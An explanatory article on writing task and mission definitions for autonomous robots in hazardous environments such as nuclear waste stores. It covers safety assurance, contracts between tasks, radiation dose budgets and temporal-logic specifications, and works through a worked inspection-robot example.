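# Defining missions for autonomous systems in hazardous environments, and why safety assurance depends on it

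## Autonomous systems, hazardous environments and safety assurance

An autonomous system is one that can make decisions without human intervention. Many are robots, and one of the best reasons to build them is to work in places that harm people, such as radioactive waste stores, underground mines, deep water and space. Whoever sends a robot into such a place usually has to show beforehand that it will behave safely. Engineers call this safety assurance, and it starts from a written account of what the robot is to do and in what conditions. A task is one bounded piece of the robot's work, such as driving to a point and measuring the radiation there. A mission is a set of tasks with one purpose in one deployment, together with the hazards and limits of that deployment.

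### Automatic, adaptive and autonomous systems

The white paper *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* (Luckcuck, Fisher, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between automatic, adaptive and autonomous systems. An automatic system gives a pre-programmed reaction to each input and probably has no internal model of its surroundings. An adaptive system uses feedback. Its controller, which engineers usually describe with differential equations, keeps measuring some quantity and correcting it. An autonomous system also takes its surroundings into account, but it chooses what to do according to its own goals and priorities. The paper does not count a thermostat as autonomous, even though it runs without human intervention, because it only reacts to the temperature.

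The white paper's example is a robot vacuum cleaner. An automatic cleaner follows the same path around the room whatever the conditions. An adaptive one might spend longer on the dirtiest area. An autonomous cleaner could do either of these things, or decide not to clean at all, because the noise would wake someone in the house or because the house will be empty tomorrow and the job will go better then.

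The distinction is less clear than it looks in the example. A programmer could write "do not clean while someone is asleep" as another fixed rule, and it would then be hard to say whether the cleaner had decided anything. The phrase "adaptive autonomous systems" also appears later in the white paper. For safety, the label probably matters less than how many different things the machine may choose to do and how much its choices depend on uncertain readings of its surroundings.

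Autonomy in this sense does not require machine learning. The decision-making part can be an agent, a program that has a set of actions, each with a condition, and chooses among those whose conditions are currently met. An engineer can read such a program and often prove things about it, which is much harder with a neural network. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a short guide from the UK's defence research laboratory, uses a narrower definition. It reserves the term for systems with AI-based components and contrasts them with highly automated systems, which cannot respond to situations that nobody anticipated.

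A system can also be autonomous in only some of its tasks. In *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments*, Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) describe a robot that carries small packages around an office by itself but relies on a person to load and unload them. Engineers have proposed several scales for degrees of autonomy, the first in 1978 for remotely operated undersea vehicles, but none is generally accepted.

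### What makes an environment hazardous

The white paper's first examples of hazards to people are radiation and toxic chemicals. Other places are too small for a person to enter. MarineLink's *Crawling to the Rescue* (2026) describes a camera-carrying crawler that Sandia National Laboratories built for two-inch pipes at Hanford, a nuclear site in Washington state where underground pipes carry contaminated waste.

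The same surroundings can also disable the robot. Different kinds of radiation have different effects on the metals in its frame, the plastics that insulate its wiring and the lubricants in its joints, and radiation can also disturb the state of its electronics. The white paper recommends working out how long each part will last under the radiation expected on the mission. If the robot fails early, there is a financial loss, and a person has to go in after it or another machine has to drag it out, possibly contaminated. The white paper therefore advises developers to demonstrate, before deployment, that people can safely reach or remove the robot even when some or all of it has failed.

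The robot can also be the source of the danger. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a project on drones that inspect underground mines. The engineers' list of hazards ranged from flying too close to a surface to the worst case, causing a fire or an explosion.

### Why operators want autonomy there

Remote control leaves decisions to a trained person and is enough for many jobs, but it depends on a working link. In September 2024, problems with a video feed halted a robot's attempt to retrieve the first sample of melted fuel from a damaged reactor at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, according to ABC News' *A glitch halts again Telesco the robot's attempt to get a sample*. It was the second suspension in less than a month. The first happened because the pipes that push the robot into the reactor's primary containment vessel were arranged incorrectly.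 Autonomy would not have prevented the pipe error, and it helps with a lost video feed only if the robot can still sense its surroundings.

Weak communication links are normal underground and under water. The mine drones that Farrell and colleagues describe fly without GPS and may lose their connection in flight, so the engineers concentrated on one autonomous ability, retracing the flight path and landing safely after a failure such as signal loss. Farrell and colleagues also describe an underwater vehicle that follows a pipe or cable. It too has no GPS, and its communications are limited. It detects the pipe by sonar, and its designers can only partly model how currents move it.

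Autonomy also helps when nobody can plan the route beforehand. A fixed script is enough if the layout of a room never changes, but where debris may have fallen across the route, an operator or the robot must be able to choose another way during the mission. If the communications link is poor, the robot has to make that choice. Both reasons for using autonomy stem from the wish to keep workers out of hazardous areas. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the UK's nuclear safety regulator, has named autonomous surveying of sites under clean-up as one way AI could reduce harm to workers.

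ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) records only limited examples of AI in operation at nuclear installations, particularly in support of safety-related functions. The report covers trials in which regulators and nuclear companies worked through proposed uses of AI together. Both uses were systems that analyse and sort images, which have far less autonomy than a robot that chooses where to drive. One aim of the project was to move gradually towards applications with more autonomy and more serious consequences of failure. The white paper describes a similar progression for a single robot, which starts under remote control, takes over a few tasks or decisions at a time, and keeps remote control as a backup.

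### A robot in a waste store

A wheeled robot may have to inspect three points in a nuclear waste store. It starts at the entrance with a map of the store, drives to each point, measures the radiation there and returns to the entrance. Nobody goes in with it. The walls sometimes cut the radio link, so the robot itself chooses which point to visit next and whether to turn back early.

This robot is invented, but it is a simplified version of a published one. *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2022) describes a Jackal, a small commercial rover, that inspects 12 points in a simulated waste store. The rover has to inspect every point where the radiation is not high. If the level at a point is too high, it has to abandon the mission and return to the entrance, because the radiation could endanger the robot and could mean that something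 in the store has gone wrong. Luckcuck and colleagues did not simulate the battery and assumed that the charge would last. That assumption is reasonable in a study of how to check software, but it means their results do not cover a rover whose battery runs out between two points.

### Hazard, risk, verification and validation

A hazard is something that can cause harm, and risk depends on how likely that harm is. *Hazard and Risk*, a page from Ireland's workplace safety authority (HSA), gives the example of water on a floor. A barrier across the room leaves the slipping hazard in place but makes the risk very small. Some definitions also include how severe the harm would be. The risk lexicon of OPSS, the UK's product safety regulator, defines risk as a function of the level of the hazard and the likelihood that it will cause harm.

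In the waste store, the containers are the hazard. Sending the robot instead of a worker removes the worker's exposure, but the hazard remains. The robot also introduces new hazards, since it might drive into a container or break down where somebody has to fetch it. Dstl adds that exposure grows with the number of systems in use and the time they run, and that the evidence needed grows with exposure. A single inspection robot that runs for an hour a week has low exposure by that measure, but the consequences of a failure could still be serious enough to require a great deal of evidence.

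Verification is checking a system against its specification, and validation is checking it against what the user needs. In Dstl's wording, the two questions are "did we build the thing right?" and "did we build the right thing?" Suppose the specification is that the robot stays at least one metre from every container. Verification establishes whether it does. A robot that passes could still fail validation if one metre was not a sensible figure, or if the people running the store should have been worrying about something other than distance from containers.

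Engineers verify autonomous systems with formal methods, physical tests and simulation. Formal methods use mathematics and logic to show that a property holds, sometimes in every possible state of a model, but the model may leave out things that matter. Physical tests use the real machine, but they are slow, can be dangerous early in development and never cover everything. Simulation falls between the two, and even a crude one can be useful. The white paper cites a study by Sotiropoulos and colleagues (2017), who took 33 bugs from a robot's field test and could reproduce all but one in a low-fidelity simulation. The study covered only one robot, and the field test had already exposed the bugs, so simulation alone might not have found them.

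All of these methods compare a system's behaviour with what it was meant to do. Suppose the robot stops two metres short of the second point and drives back to the entrance. It has failed if its instructions were to measure at all three points whatever the readings, but it may have behaved correctly if they were to turn back on a high reading. Someone watching on a camera could not tell which without knowing the instructions. Dstl makes the general point that without requirements nobody can demonstrate confidence in a system's behaviour, because nobody knows what the system was for.

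Autonomy makes good requirements harder to write. For a traditional system, engineers break a clear overall intent down into precise low-level requirements, test those, and use the results to support claims about the whole system. Autonomous systems have to work in uncertain surroundings, so their requirements tend to be vague or ambiguous, and Dstl observes that the separate pieces of evidence then fit together less well. Luckcuck and colleagues, whose method depends on precise conditions for each part of the rover's software, warn that even these conditions must be validated against what the system needs to do.

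### Assurance and the safety case

The white paper's glossary defines assurance as justified confidence in a property, which is less than a guarantee. Dstl advises anyone assembling the evidence to try to make the system misbehave as well as collect favourable results. It adds that a team that has found no negative evidence probably has not looked hard enough.

Hawkins and colleagues use a common definition, in which a safety case is an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for one particular application in one particular environment. Because the definition specifies both the application and the environment, a convincing case for the three-point inspection would not cover the same robot carrying waste containers, or the same inspection in a different building.

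In the UK nuclear industry, the organisation responsible for a site or operation is called the dutyholder. ONR's *Safety cases*, the regulator's guide for its own inspectors, makes the dutyholder both the owner and the main user of the safety case, so a company that sells an inspection robot to the site does not take over the dutyholder's legal responsibility. ONR issued the guide in 2026 to replace two older ones, after a government-commissioned taskforce called for a fundamental reset of how the industry develops safety cases. The stated aim in ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) is to return to practical documents that people use to run a site safely, and move away from those that exist mainly to satisfy the regulatory process.

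### Two guidance documents

None of this is a settled method for autonomous systems. In a June 2026 report on a workshop of about 30 specialists, Farrell and colleagues still call the assurance of autonomous systems unresolved. Luckcuck, Fisher and Dennis were among them, so that judgement comes partly from people who had already tried to write the principles down.

Their white paper is dated 14 June 2021. Matt Luckcuck was then at Maynooth University in Ireland, and Michael Fisher and Louise Dennis at the University of Manchester. The other three authors, Steve Frost, Andy White and Doug Styles, came from ONR. The work belonged to a research project called Robotics and AI in Nuclear, which UK Research and Innovation funded. The intended readers are developers, and the white paper is meant as an addition to existing standards for robots, electronics and safety-critical software, which gave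 no guidance on autonomy. It has seven main recommendations:

1. Remember both hardware and software when assuring the system.
2. Include ethical risks in the hazard assessment, alongside safety and security.
3. Combine several methods of verification and validation, and use the strongest on the parts that matter most for safety.
4. Make the autonomous components as transparent and verifiable as possible.
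5. Define clearly the tasks and missions that the system will perform.
6. Check the system while it runs as well as before it runs.
7. Keep the requirements traceable through design and development and into the deployed system.

The white paper describes traceability as crucial for the organisations that build these systems and have to justify using them. Traceability requires written requirements, which come from defining the tasks and missions. The choice of materials depends on the same definitions. For example, engineers can't choose cable insulation without knowing where the robot is going and for how long. Checks during operation also depend on these definitions, because they compare the robot's actual behaviour with a description of correct behaviour.

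The guidance by Hawkins and colleagues, usually known as SACE, comes from the Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York. It first appeared in July 2022, and version 1.1 followed in July 2026, with most of the changes in the part on verification. It is for safety engineers, developers, and the reviewers who judge whether a safety case is good enough. Unlike the white paper, which lists principles, SACE is a step-by-step process with reusable patterns for the safety argument each step should produce. Its examples include self-driving cars, a shuttle bus and an office delivery robot.

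SACE's scope is deliberately limited. It covers the work before deployment, for one system at a time, and leaves components that use machine learning to a companion guide. It excludes ethical questions, which the white paper includes in the hazard assessment. It also doesn't define how safe is safe enough. Hawkins and colleagues assume that an acceptable definition of "sufficiently safe" already exists, but say that writing one for an autonomous system can be extremely challenging, partly because people may tolerate less or more risk from a machine that makes its own decisions than from one that does not.

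## What a task definition and a mission definition contain

### The fields of a task definition

The 2021 white paper *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems* lists what a task definition should record: the task's context, its inputs, its preconditions, a description of how the robot performs it, the expected outputs and the postconditions. Inputs are the information the robot needs, such as a map and the coordinates of a point. Preconditions are what must be true before the robot starts. Outputs are what the robot produces, such as a radiation reading. Postconditions are what the task must have made true by its end, such as that the robot is standing still at the right point.

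The remaining fields cover possible causes of failure, how the robot should recover, and which fallback task it should switch to. A fallback task either gets the robot out of the failure safely or brings it to a failsafe state, such as standing still with its motors off.

The white paper recommends two levels of description, a high level that gives the preconditions and postconditions and a low level that gives a procedure, such as a flowchart. Developers then check the robot's program against both, because a program can satisfy one and violate the other. For example, a robot could reach the right point, as its postcondition requires, but get there by squeezing between two stacks of containers instead of taking the main aisle, as the procedure requires.

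Some software tools for robots use similar fields and add invariants, which are conditions that must stay true for as long as the task runs. In *SkiNet, A Petri Net Generation Tool* (2022), the example task of going somewhere can start only if the robot has power and is able to move, and it ends immediately if an invariant fails. *SkiROS2* (2023) calls invariants "hold-conditions" and checks them at every step of execution. The white paper's list of fields is open-ended and does not mention invariants, but a robot in a waste store needs them, since a battery with enough charge at the start may not have enough halfway through. *PROSKILL* (2024), a language for writing robot skills, includes a field for how long the action takes. Its software checks postconditions but does not enforce them, so if one is false, the check fails and somebody still has to decide what the robot does next.

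### What a mission definition adds

For work in radiation, the white paper calls for an agreed mission definition that includes the duration, the forecast dose rate, the operational requirements and the hazards expected in the environment.

A mission definition also includes the assumptions behind the mission. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop with six UK regulatory and assurance bodies. One of its cases is a small wheeled robot that photographs a room containing radioactive material. The mission assumes that someone supplies a detailed map of the inspection points, that the charging station is outside the room, and that radiation levels stay stable once the robot is inside. People can check the first two before they send the robot in, but the third is a prediction, and the accuracy of the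 forecast dose rate depends on it. Participants also raised the difficulty of reusing robots for tasks beyond their original safety limits. A written mission helps because it makes clear that the same driving and measuring tasks in a more radioactive room are a different mission.

Two missions can contain almost the same tasks and still differ in what counts as safe. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that patrols four points in a nuclear store in a strict order, measures the dose rate at each and sends the results to a remote station. It has to avoid forbidden zones and end the mission early if the battery runs low. Above one dose-rate threshold it slows down, and above a second it halts and waits for retrieval. The rover in the study by Luckcuck and colleagues instead drives back to the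 entrance when a reading is too high. A halted robot cannot hit anything but goes on absorbing radiation, while a returning robot escapes the radiation only if its route is clear and its electronics still work. Neither choice is right for every store, so the mission definition has to state which one applies.

### Tasks as contracts

Preconditions and postconditions together work like a contract. If the preconditions hold when the task starts, the task guarantees its postconditions. If they do not, anything the robot does is consistent with the contract.

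A planner can join two tasks only if the first one's postcondition implies the second one's precondition. *Implies* is meant strictly: every situation that satisfies the postcondition must also satisfy the precondition. *A Review of Robot Learning for Manipulation* (2019) gives this as the rule by which planners put robot skills in order. Luckcuck and colleagues use the same rule to connect the parts of a robot's software. They write A for what a part assumes, G for what it guarantees, and a diamond, borrowed from temporal logic, for "eventually":

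- A₁ ⇒ ◇G₁ (the first part keeps its contract)
- A₂ ⇒ ◇G₂ (the second part keeps its contract)
- G₁ ⇒ A₂ (the first guarantee implies the second assumption)
- therefore A₁ ⇒ ◇G₂

The argument extends to any number of parts in a row, and it lets engineers verify each part separately, by whatever method suits it, and then draw a conclusion about the whole. But "eventually" sets no deadline. A robot that took a week to reach the first point would satisfy the rule, though radiation would probably ruin it. Luckcuck and colleagues leave exact timing to a later stage of development. In a mission definition, the duration sets the time limit.

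A contract also has to match the site's requirements. In the first requirement in Luckcuck and colleagues' study, the rover goes on inspecting as long as the radiation level is not "red", which means 250 or more on the sensor's scale. The contract for the rover's decision-making program also sends it back at "orange", which starts at 120. A rover that followed this contract would turn back at readings between 120 and 250, when the requirement is to keep inspecting. That may be a sensible precaution, but someone has to notice the difference and decide which threshold to use.

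### A chain that breaks

Suppose the waste-store robot's driving task guarantees that the robot stops within 25 cm of the marked point, and the measuring task requires as a precondition that it is within 10 cm. A robot that stops 20 cm away meets the driving task's contract but not the measuring task's precondition. The sequence can therefore fail even though neither task has a fault.

Close to a small source, radiation falls roughly with the square of the distance. If the marked point is 1 m from a leaking container and the robot stops 25 cm further back, the reading is about 64% of the correct value (1 ÷ 1.25²). A true level of 12 grays per hour (the gray is the unit of absorbed radiation dose) would appear as 7.7. A robot instructed to turn back above 10 would carry on, and the site would receive a reading that makes the area seem safer than it is.

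These distances are close to measured ones. Luckcuck and colleagues sent their simulated rover to random places 47 times, and it stopped 21.4 cm from the goal on average and 43 cm away at worst. They concluded that the navigation software met its contract, although the worst run exceeded their tolerance of 25 cm. The reported standard deviation, 4 mm, cannot be right for runs that ranged from 8 cm to 43 cm, so it is unclear how often the rover stopped outside the tolerance. The contract concerns the robot's estimated position, which may explain why they judged it met despite the worst run, but a detector measures radiation at the robot's actual position.

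Chains of learned skills fail in the same way. Wagh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Recovering from Observation-Space Shift at Long-Horizon Skill Seams*, tested a simulated robot arm on sequences of three kitchen and living-room tasks. Each skill succeeded 79% of the time on average when it started from the conditions of its training. If success at each step were independent, about half of the sequences would have succeeded (0.79³ ≈ 0.49). Instead, 88.5% got through the first skill, 34.3% through the first two and 7.6% through all three. These were the ten worst sequences in the benchmark, so a drop this large is not typical. The main cause was what earlier skills had left behind, such as an open drawer or an object out of place. When the experimenters put the whole scene back in order in the simulator, success rose to 51.8%, close to the 49% expected if steps were independent.

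Rui, Zuo and colleagues (2026) give a simpler example in *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition*. A robot drives up to a can and then has to pick it up. "The can is visible" is a plausible postcondition for driving, but the grasp needs the can within reach of the arm. When they changed the check from "in the same area" to "within arm's reach", the robot made 25 more attempts to drive closer and completed one task it had previously failed, turning on a radio. Most failures still came from poor control of the movement itself.

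Engineers can repair a broken chain by tightening the first postcondition, loosening the second precondition or putting another task in between. The waste-store robot could drive more precisely, use a measuring method that tolerates 25 cm, or creep forward until a floor marker is directly below it. For learned skills, *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation* (2026) loosens the precondition by training each skill from the states in which the previous one ended. Wagh and colleagues inserted a learned tidying-up step, which raised success from 7.6% to 26.5%. They point out that tidying up can also break a precondition, for example by closing a drawer when the next task is to put something in it.

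### Procedures, prohibitions and permitted actions

Contracts specify what must be true at the start and end of a task. The definition's limits on the robot's behaviour determine how much the robot may decide in between.

A fixed procedure gives the steps and their order. The patrol in Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues' mission is largely of this kind, since the robot must visit its four points in one order without deviation. Such a mission is the easiest to check because an observer can see at once when the robot departs from it. But if something blocks the route, the robot can only stop or give up without collecting the store's readings, unless the author foresaw the obstacle and wrote a branch for it.

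A goal with prohibitions gives the robot far more freedom. The waste-store robot might have to measure at all three points, never come within 1 m of a container and never enter a marked zone. It can then go round debris and choose the order of its measurements. But it is also allowed to do anything that nobody thought to forbid. It could park across an emergency exit or drag a loose cable behind it without breaking a rule. Adding prohibitions helps only with the cases that someone has imagined.

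A robot given a list of permitted actions may do only what is on the list, so a forgotten item usually makes it less useful. For example, a robot with no permitted action for pushing a plastic sheet aside will turn back when it meets one. In *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) propose a waste-store rover whose decision-making program chooses among plans that people wrote beforehand. If the rover detects an obstacle on the way to one point, the program switches to the plan for another. An inspector could also ask why the rover can't go to a certain point, and the program would test the instruction without moving the rover and answer that the point is too close to a storage drum. The three had not yet built this design.

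A short list of commands can still allow a wide range of behaviour. The rover in Luckcuck and colleagues' study has only two commands, move and inspect, but the move command accepts any pair of coordinates. The contract narrows this by specifying which point may come next. The waste-store robot has three points to visit and can turn back at any stage, which gives 16 possible sequences of visits, few enough to examine one by one. With 12 points, there are about 479 million orders for visiting all of them alone, so engineers need general rules or automated checking.

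Practical definitions mix these methods. The system can choose the next point freely but follow a fixed procedure for the last metre before a container, because a mistake there does the most damage.

### The inspection mission written out

The waste-store robot needs three tasks. All the figures in the table and in the mission below are illustrative.

| Field | Drive to a point | Measure radiation | Return to the entrance |
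|---|---|---|---|
| Context and inputs | Map, current position, coordinates of the point | Number of the point, detector settings | Map, record of the path so far |
| Preconditions | Position known to 5 cm; enough charge for the drive, the measurement and the return, plus 20% | Robot stationary within 10 cm of the point; detector has passed its self-test | Position known, or path record intact; enough charge for the return |
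| Steps | Plan a route, drive at up to 0.3 m/s, slow down for the last metre, stop | Take readings for 60 seconds, average them, store the result | Plan a route or retrace the path, drive, stop |
| Outputs | Final position | Dose rate, time and place | Final position, all stored readings |
| Postconditions | Robot stationary within 10 cm of the point | One valid reading for this point in memory | Robot stationary inside the collection area |
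| Causes of failure | Blocked route, lost position, wheel fault | Detector fault, unsteady readings | Blocked route, lost position, wheel fault |
| Recovery | Try one other route | Repeat once | Try one other route |
| Fallback task | Return to the entrance | Record the point as unmeasured, then return | Stop, switch on a beacon, wait for a recovery machine |

The driving task's postcondition now matches the position that the measuring task requires. The measuring task also requires a detector self-test, which driving does not guarantee, so the robot has to run the test on arrival.

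The mission definition adds the rest:

- **Purpose:** one valid reading at each of three points, with the robot back at the entrance.
- **Duration:** at most 2 hours in the store. The robot starts back after 1 hour 45 minutes at the latest, since the return can take 15 minutes.
- **Forecast dose rate:** 5 Gy per hour, averaged over the mission.
- **Hazards:** radiation, containers, debris on the floor, loss of the radio link.
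- **Operational requirements:** nobody else is in the store; the robot keeps its readings on board, because the link is unreliable.
- **Prohibitions:** no approach within 1 m of a container and no entry into marked zones.
- **Reasons to turn back early:** a reading above 10 Gy per hour, an accumulated dose of 8.75 Gy, or only enough charge for the return and the reserve.
- **Assumptions:** the map is up to date, and radiation stays steady during the mission.

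A robot that returns early for one of the listed reasons has behaved correctly, even if it has stored only one reading. It should log which reason applied.

Engineers calculate the dose budget from the mission's duration and the forecast dose rate. At 5 Gy per hour, the robot receives 10 Gy in a 2-hour mission. If its camera is rated for 200 Gy and the engineers apply a safety factor of 2, they plan to use only 100 Gy, which is enough for 10 missions. Other parts have their own ratings, and the part that wears out first determines when the robot needs maintenance.

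Suppose the site adds a fourth point and the mission takes 3 hours. The camera then absorbs 15 Gy per mission and lasts 6 missions, because a seventh would bring its total to 105 Gy. If the maintenance team still replaces the camera after every tenth mission, it will absorb 150 Gy before each replacement, and the safety factor will fall from 2 to 1.33. With 4-hour missions, the tenth would use up the full 200 Gy. The driving and measuring tasks have not changed and each still meets its contract, so checking them again would not reveal the problem, which shows up only in the mission definition.

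The limit on accumulated dose keeps the robot close to its dose budget if the forecast is wrong. At the forecast rate, the robot reaches 8.75 Gy after 1 hour 45 minutes and absorbs another 1.25 Gy on the way back, for a total of 10 Gy. If the rate were 10 Gy per hour throughout, the robot would turn back after about 52 minutes and finish with 11.25 Gy, slightly over budget. With only the 2-hour limit, it would absorb 20 Gy.

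Calculating the dose can also show that a rule is doubtful. The robot in Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues' mission slows down above the first threshold, partly to limit its exposure to radiation. Over a given stretch at a given dose rate, driving at half speed doubles the dose. Slowing down could still help if it lets the robot stop before it enters an area with a higher dose rate, but then the definition should give this as the reason.

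### Starting from the way people do the job

When a robot takes over a task from a person, the white paper advises developers to start by analysing how the person does it safely. They should then build a system that copies the human method, and show that it is acceptably safe, before adding improvements that a robot's abilities make possible.

One reason is that written procedures are often incomplete. Experienced workers may know that a certain door sticks, or that a reading taken near one wall is always high, and the white paper calls for the definition to include their actual safe practice as well as the documented one. The analysis also provides requirements to verify against. People who know the job can also more easily notice when a robot is going wrong if it works in a familiar way. Fisher, Dennis and Luckcuck (2022), in *Can we use autonomous robotic systems in hazardous environments?*,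 describe the aim as ensuring that "the decisions it makes are those we would have made".

Comparing a robot's task with the same job done by people can show what the robot's task leaves out. In the workshop report by Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, divers who inspect the poles of a pier clear away marine growth, examine and photograph the poles, take measurements, run tests and sometimes collect samples. The outline for the two robots that would do the inspection has them map each pole, check it visually and pinch it with a gripper. The outline does not include clearing the growth, which may hide most of the pole from a camera.

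Some jobs have no human method to copy. Nobody has ever walked round the waste store with a detector, because at 5 Gy per hour a person could receive a fatal dose in about an hour. The nearest equivalent is an operator driving the robot by remote control, and the white paper's staged handover of decisions usually begins with this arrangement. Each stage gives developers a small amount of new behaviour to verify and workers time to gain confidence in it. In the waste store, the operator might first do all the driving while the robot keeps a log. Next, the software could suggest which point to visit, with the operator still deciding. The white paper recommends such decision-support systems as prototypes because they test the software's decision-making without giving it physical control. The robot could then drive itself between points the operator picks, and finally choose the order of the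 points and decide when to turn back.

Logs from the early stages record how people do the task safely, and developers can later compare the robot's choices with those records. The white paper requires the operators' informed consent for the logging and calls for proof that it has not become surveillance. In this store, however, remote control works only where there is a radio link, so the logs will have the least data on the places where the robot most needs to decide for itself.

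Since remote control remains as a backup after the last stage, the mission definition should specify when the robot must obey the operator. In the mission described by Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, the robot prevents unsafe overrides by ignoring the operator's commands once it has slowed down or halted because of high radiation. This protects against hasty commands, but it also removes the backup when an operator might want to drive the robot out.

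### How much detail is too much

Detailed definitions seem to defeat the purpose of autonomy. According to the white paper, autonomous software is often developed because it can behave flexibly in unexpected ways. If the person defining a task has to foresee every step, the robot can handle only what that person foresaw, which makes it closer to an automatic machine than an autonomous one by the white paper's own distinction. Writing and checking the procedure also takes time, and one unforeseen obstacle, such as a fallen pipe, may make it useless.

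A definition can be exact about results and limits without prescribing the method. In an example from *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (2026), a simulated warehouse robot must follow a 12 m route and stop within 10 cm of its dock in at most 90 seconds, without exceeding 0.5 m/s. All four numbers are easy to check. A worker may cross the robot's path, but the route takes only 24 seconds at full speed, so the controller has more than a minute to slow down, wait or go round the worker.

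This reply only partly works. The white paper calls for a low-level procedure as well as the conditions, and although a flowchart can contain choices, someone has to draw each branch. Components that learn their behaviour from data may have no procedure to draw. For these, the white paper recommends defining the goal and what the component must avoid before using it, and having a runtime monitor, which is simpler software, enforce both during operation. Definitions that cover only results can also miss conflicts inside the robot. In one case in the warehouse study, a controller satisfies the mission's requirement but breaks an assumption that a neighbouring component relies on. The less a definition specifies about method, the more its safety depends on someone having found and recorded all such assumptions.

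## Writing missions in formal languages

A mission definition in English can have every field filled in and still not specify the order in which things should happen, or how soon. In a formal language, every expression has exactly one meaning, so software can check a robot's design or behaviour against a mission written in that language.

### One instruction, several missions

*Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues, 2019) discusses the instruction "the robot shall visit the kitchen and the office". This may mean visiting the rooms in either order, or visiting the kitchen first. If the kitchen comes first, the instruction may still allow the robot to pass through the office on the way, as long as it returns there afterwards, or it may forbid this. An even stricter reading also forbids a second visit to the kitchen before the office. Someone might reasonably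 want any of these, and the person giving the instruction may not notice that there is a choice to make.

Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about order and time. Robotics researchers mostly use linear temporal logic (LTL), which treats a run of the robot as a sequence of moments. At each moment, simple statements such as "the robot is in the kitchen" are either true or false. Three operators do most of the work:

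- **G p** (always): p is true now and at every later moment.
- **F p** (eventually): p is true now or at some later moment.
- **p U q** (until): q becomes true at some moment, and p is true at every moment before that.

The other symbols are ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and → for "if ... then". An engineer who wants the robot to visit the kitchen before the office might write F(kitchen ∧ F office), which means that at some moment the robot is in the kitchen and is in the office then or later. But a robot that goes to the office, then the kitchen, then the office again also satisfies this formula. Menghi and colleagues rule out the early visit by adding (¬office) U kitchen, which requires the robot to stay out of the office until it has been in the kitchen.

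In *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, Quartey (2026) notes another gap. A robot can satisfy F(kitchen ∧ F fridge) in a single moment if it can be in the kitchen and at the fridge at the same time. Most fridges are in kitchens, so a robot could meet this requirement by driving straight to the fridge.

### A formula for the inspection mission

Suppose the waste store's operators want the three readings in order, starting where they expect the least radiation, so that a surprisingly high reading turns the robot back before it reaches the worst place. Let *reading1* be true at the moment when the robot stores its reading for point 1, and so on. The order is then:

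(¬reading2 U reading1) ∧ (¬reading3 U reading2) ∧ F reading3

The forbidden area needs only G ¬zone. For a low battery, the clause is G(low → (¬reading U entrance)), where *reading* means a reading at any of the three points. It requires the robot to reach the entrance and to take no reading before it does. G(low → F entrance) is not enough, because it lets the robot take further readings before it goes back.

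These clauses conflict when the battery runs low after two readings. The robot has to return, but F reading3 still requires a third reading. A robot that came back and stayed at the entrance would violate the formula, even though its behaviour is correct under the mission definition. One repair is to require F(reading3 ∨ stop) instead, where *stop* stands for any of the mission's reasons to turn back.

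The two "until" clauses also need repair, because p U q requires q to happen, but a robot that turns back after its first reading never takes the second. Weak until, written W, drops this requirement, so p W q is also true if q never happens and p stays true forever.

The last clause concerns the return at the end of the mission. F entrance would be useless, because the robot starts at the entrance and so satisfies it before moving. The return has to come after the third reading. The whole formula joins five clauses with "and":

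| Requirement | Clause |
|---|---|
| Take the readings in order | (¬reading2 W reading1) ∧ (¬reading3 W reading2) |
| Take all three, unless there is a reason to turn back | F(reading3 ∨ stop) |
| Stay out of the marked zone | G ¬zone |
| Once there is a reason to turn back, take no more readings before reaching the entrance | G(stop → X(¬reading U entrance)) |
| Return after the third reading | G(reading3 → F entrance) |

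X means "at the next moment". The fourth clause needs it because a high reading makes *stop* true at the same moment the robot stores that reading, so the ban on readings can only start afterwards.

### Limits with numbers and deadlines

LTL puts moments in order but does not measure the time between them, so the two-hour limit on the mission has no place in this formula. Signal temporal logic (STL) adds measured quantities and time intervals. In Conner, Luzier and colleagues' *Realizability Is Not Enough* (2026), the definition is that STL extends temporal reasoning from true-or-false statements to continuous, real-valued signals. With times in minutes, the waste-store mission could include:

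- G[0,120] (distance ≥ 1): for two hours, the robot stays at least 1 m from every container.
- G(stop → F[0,15] entrance): the robot is at the entrance within 15 minutes of any reason to turn back.

Software can also calculate the margin by which a run satisfies such a formula. If the formula requires a distance of at least 1 m, a robot whose closest approach was 1.4 m had 40 cm to spare. However, the calculation relies on the robot's own estimate of its distance, so any error in that estimate also affects the margin.

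Time limits also let a specification permit brief violations. Etumi, Taylor and Farrell (2025), in *Towards A Catalogue of Requirement Patterns for Space Robotic Missions*, interviewed five specialists, three of them from government-funded space organisations. Several said that a robot might enter a dangerous zone for a short, acceptable time. Standard LTL cannot express this, but STL can. With times in seconds, G(zone → F[0,10] ¬zone) requires that whenever the robot is in the zone, it leaves within 10 seconds.

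### Specification patterns

To save engineers from repeating this work for every mission, Menghi and colleagues looked for requirements that recur. They found 245 mission requirements, written in English, in 306 papers on robot movement published by four leading robotics conferences and journals between 2013 and 2017. From these they built a catalogue of 22 specification patterns, each pairing a common requirement with a ready-made formula. Ten patterns are for visiting and patrolling places, six for avoiding them, and six for reacting to events or waiting for them. For example, an engineer can pick "ordered visit" and fill in the names of the rooms.

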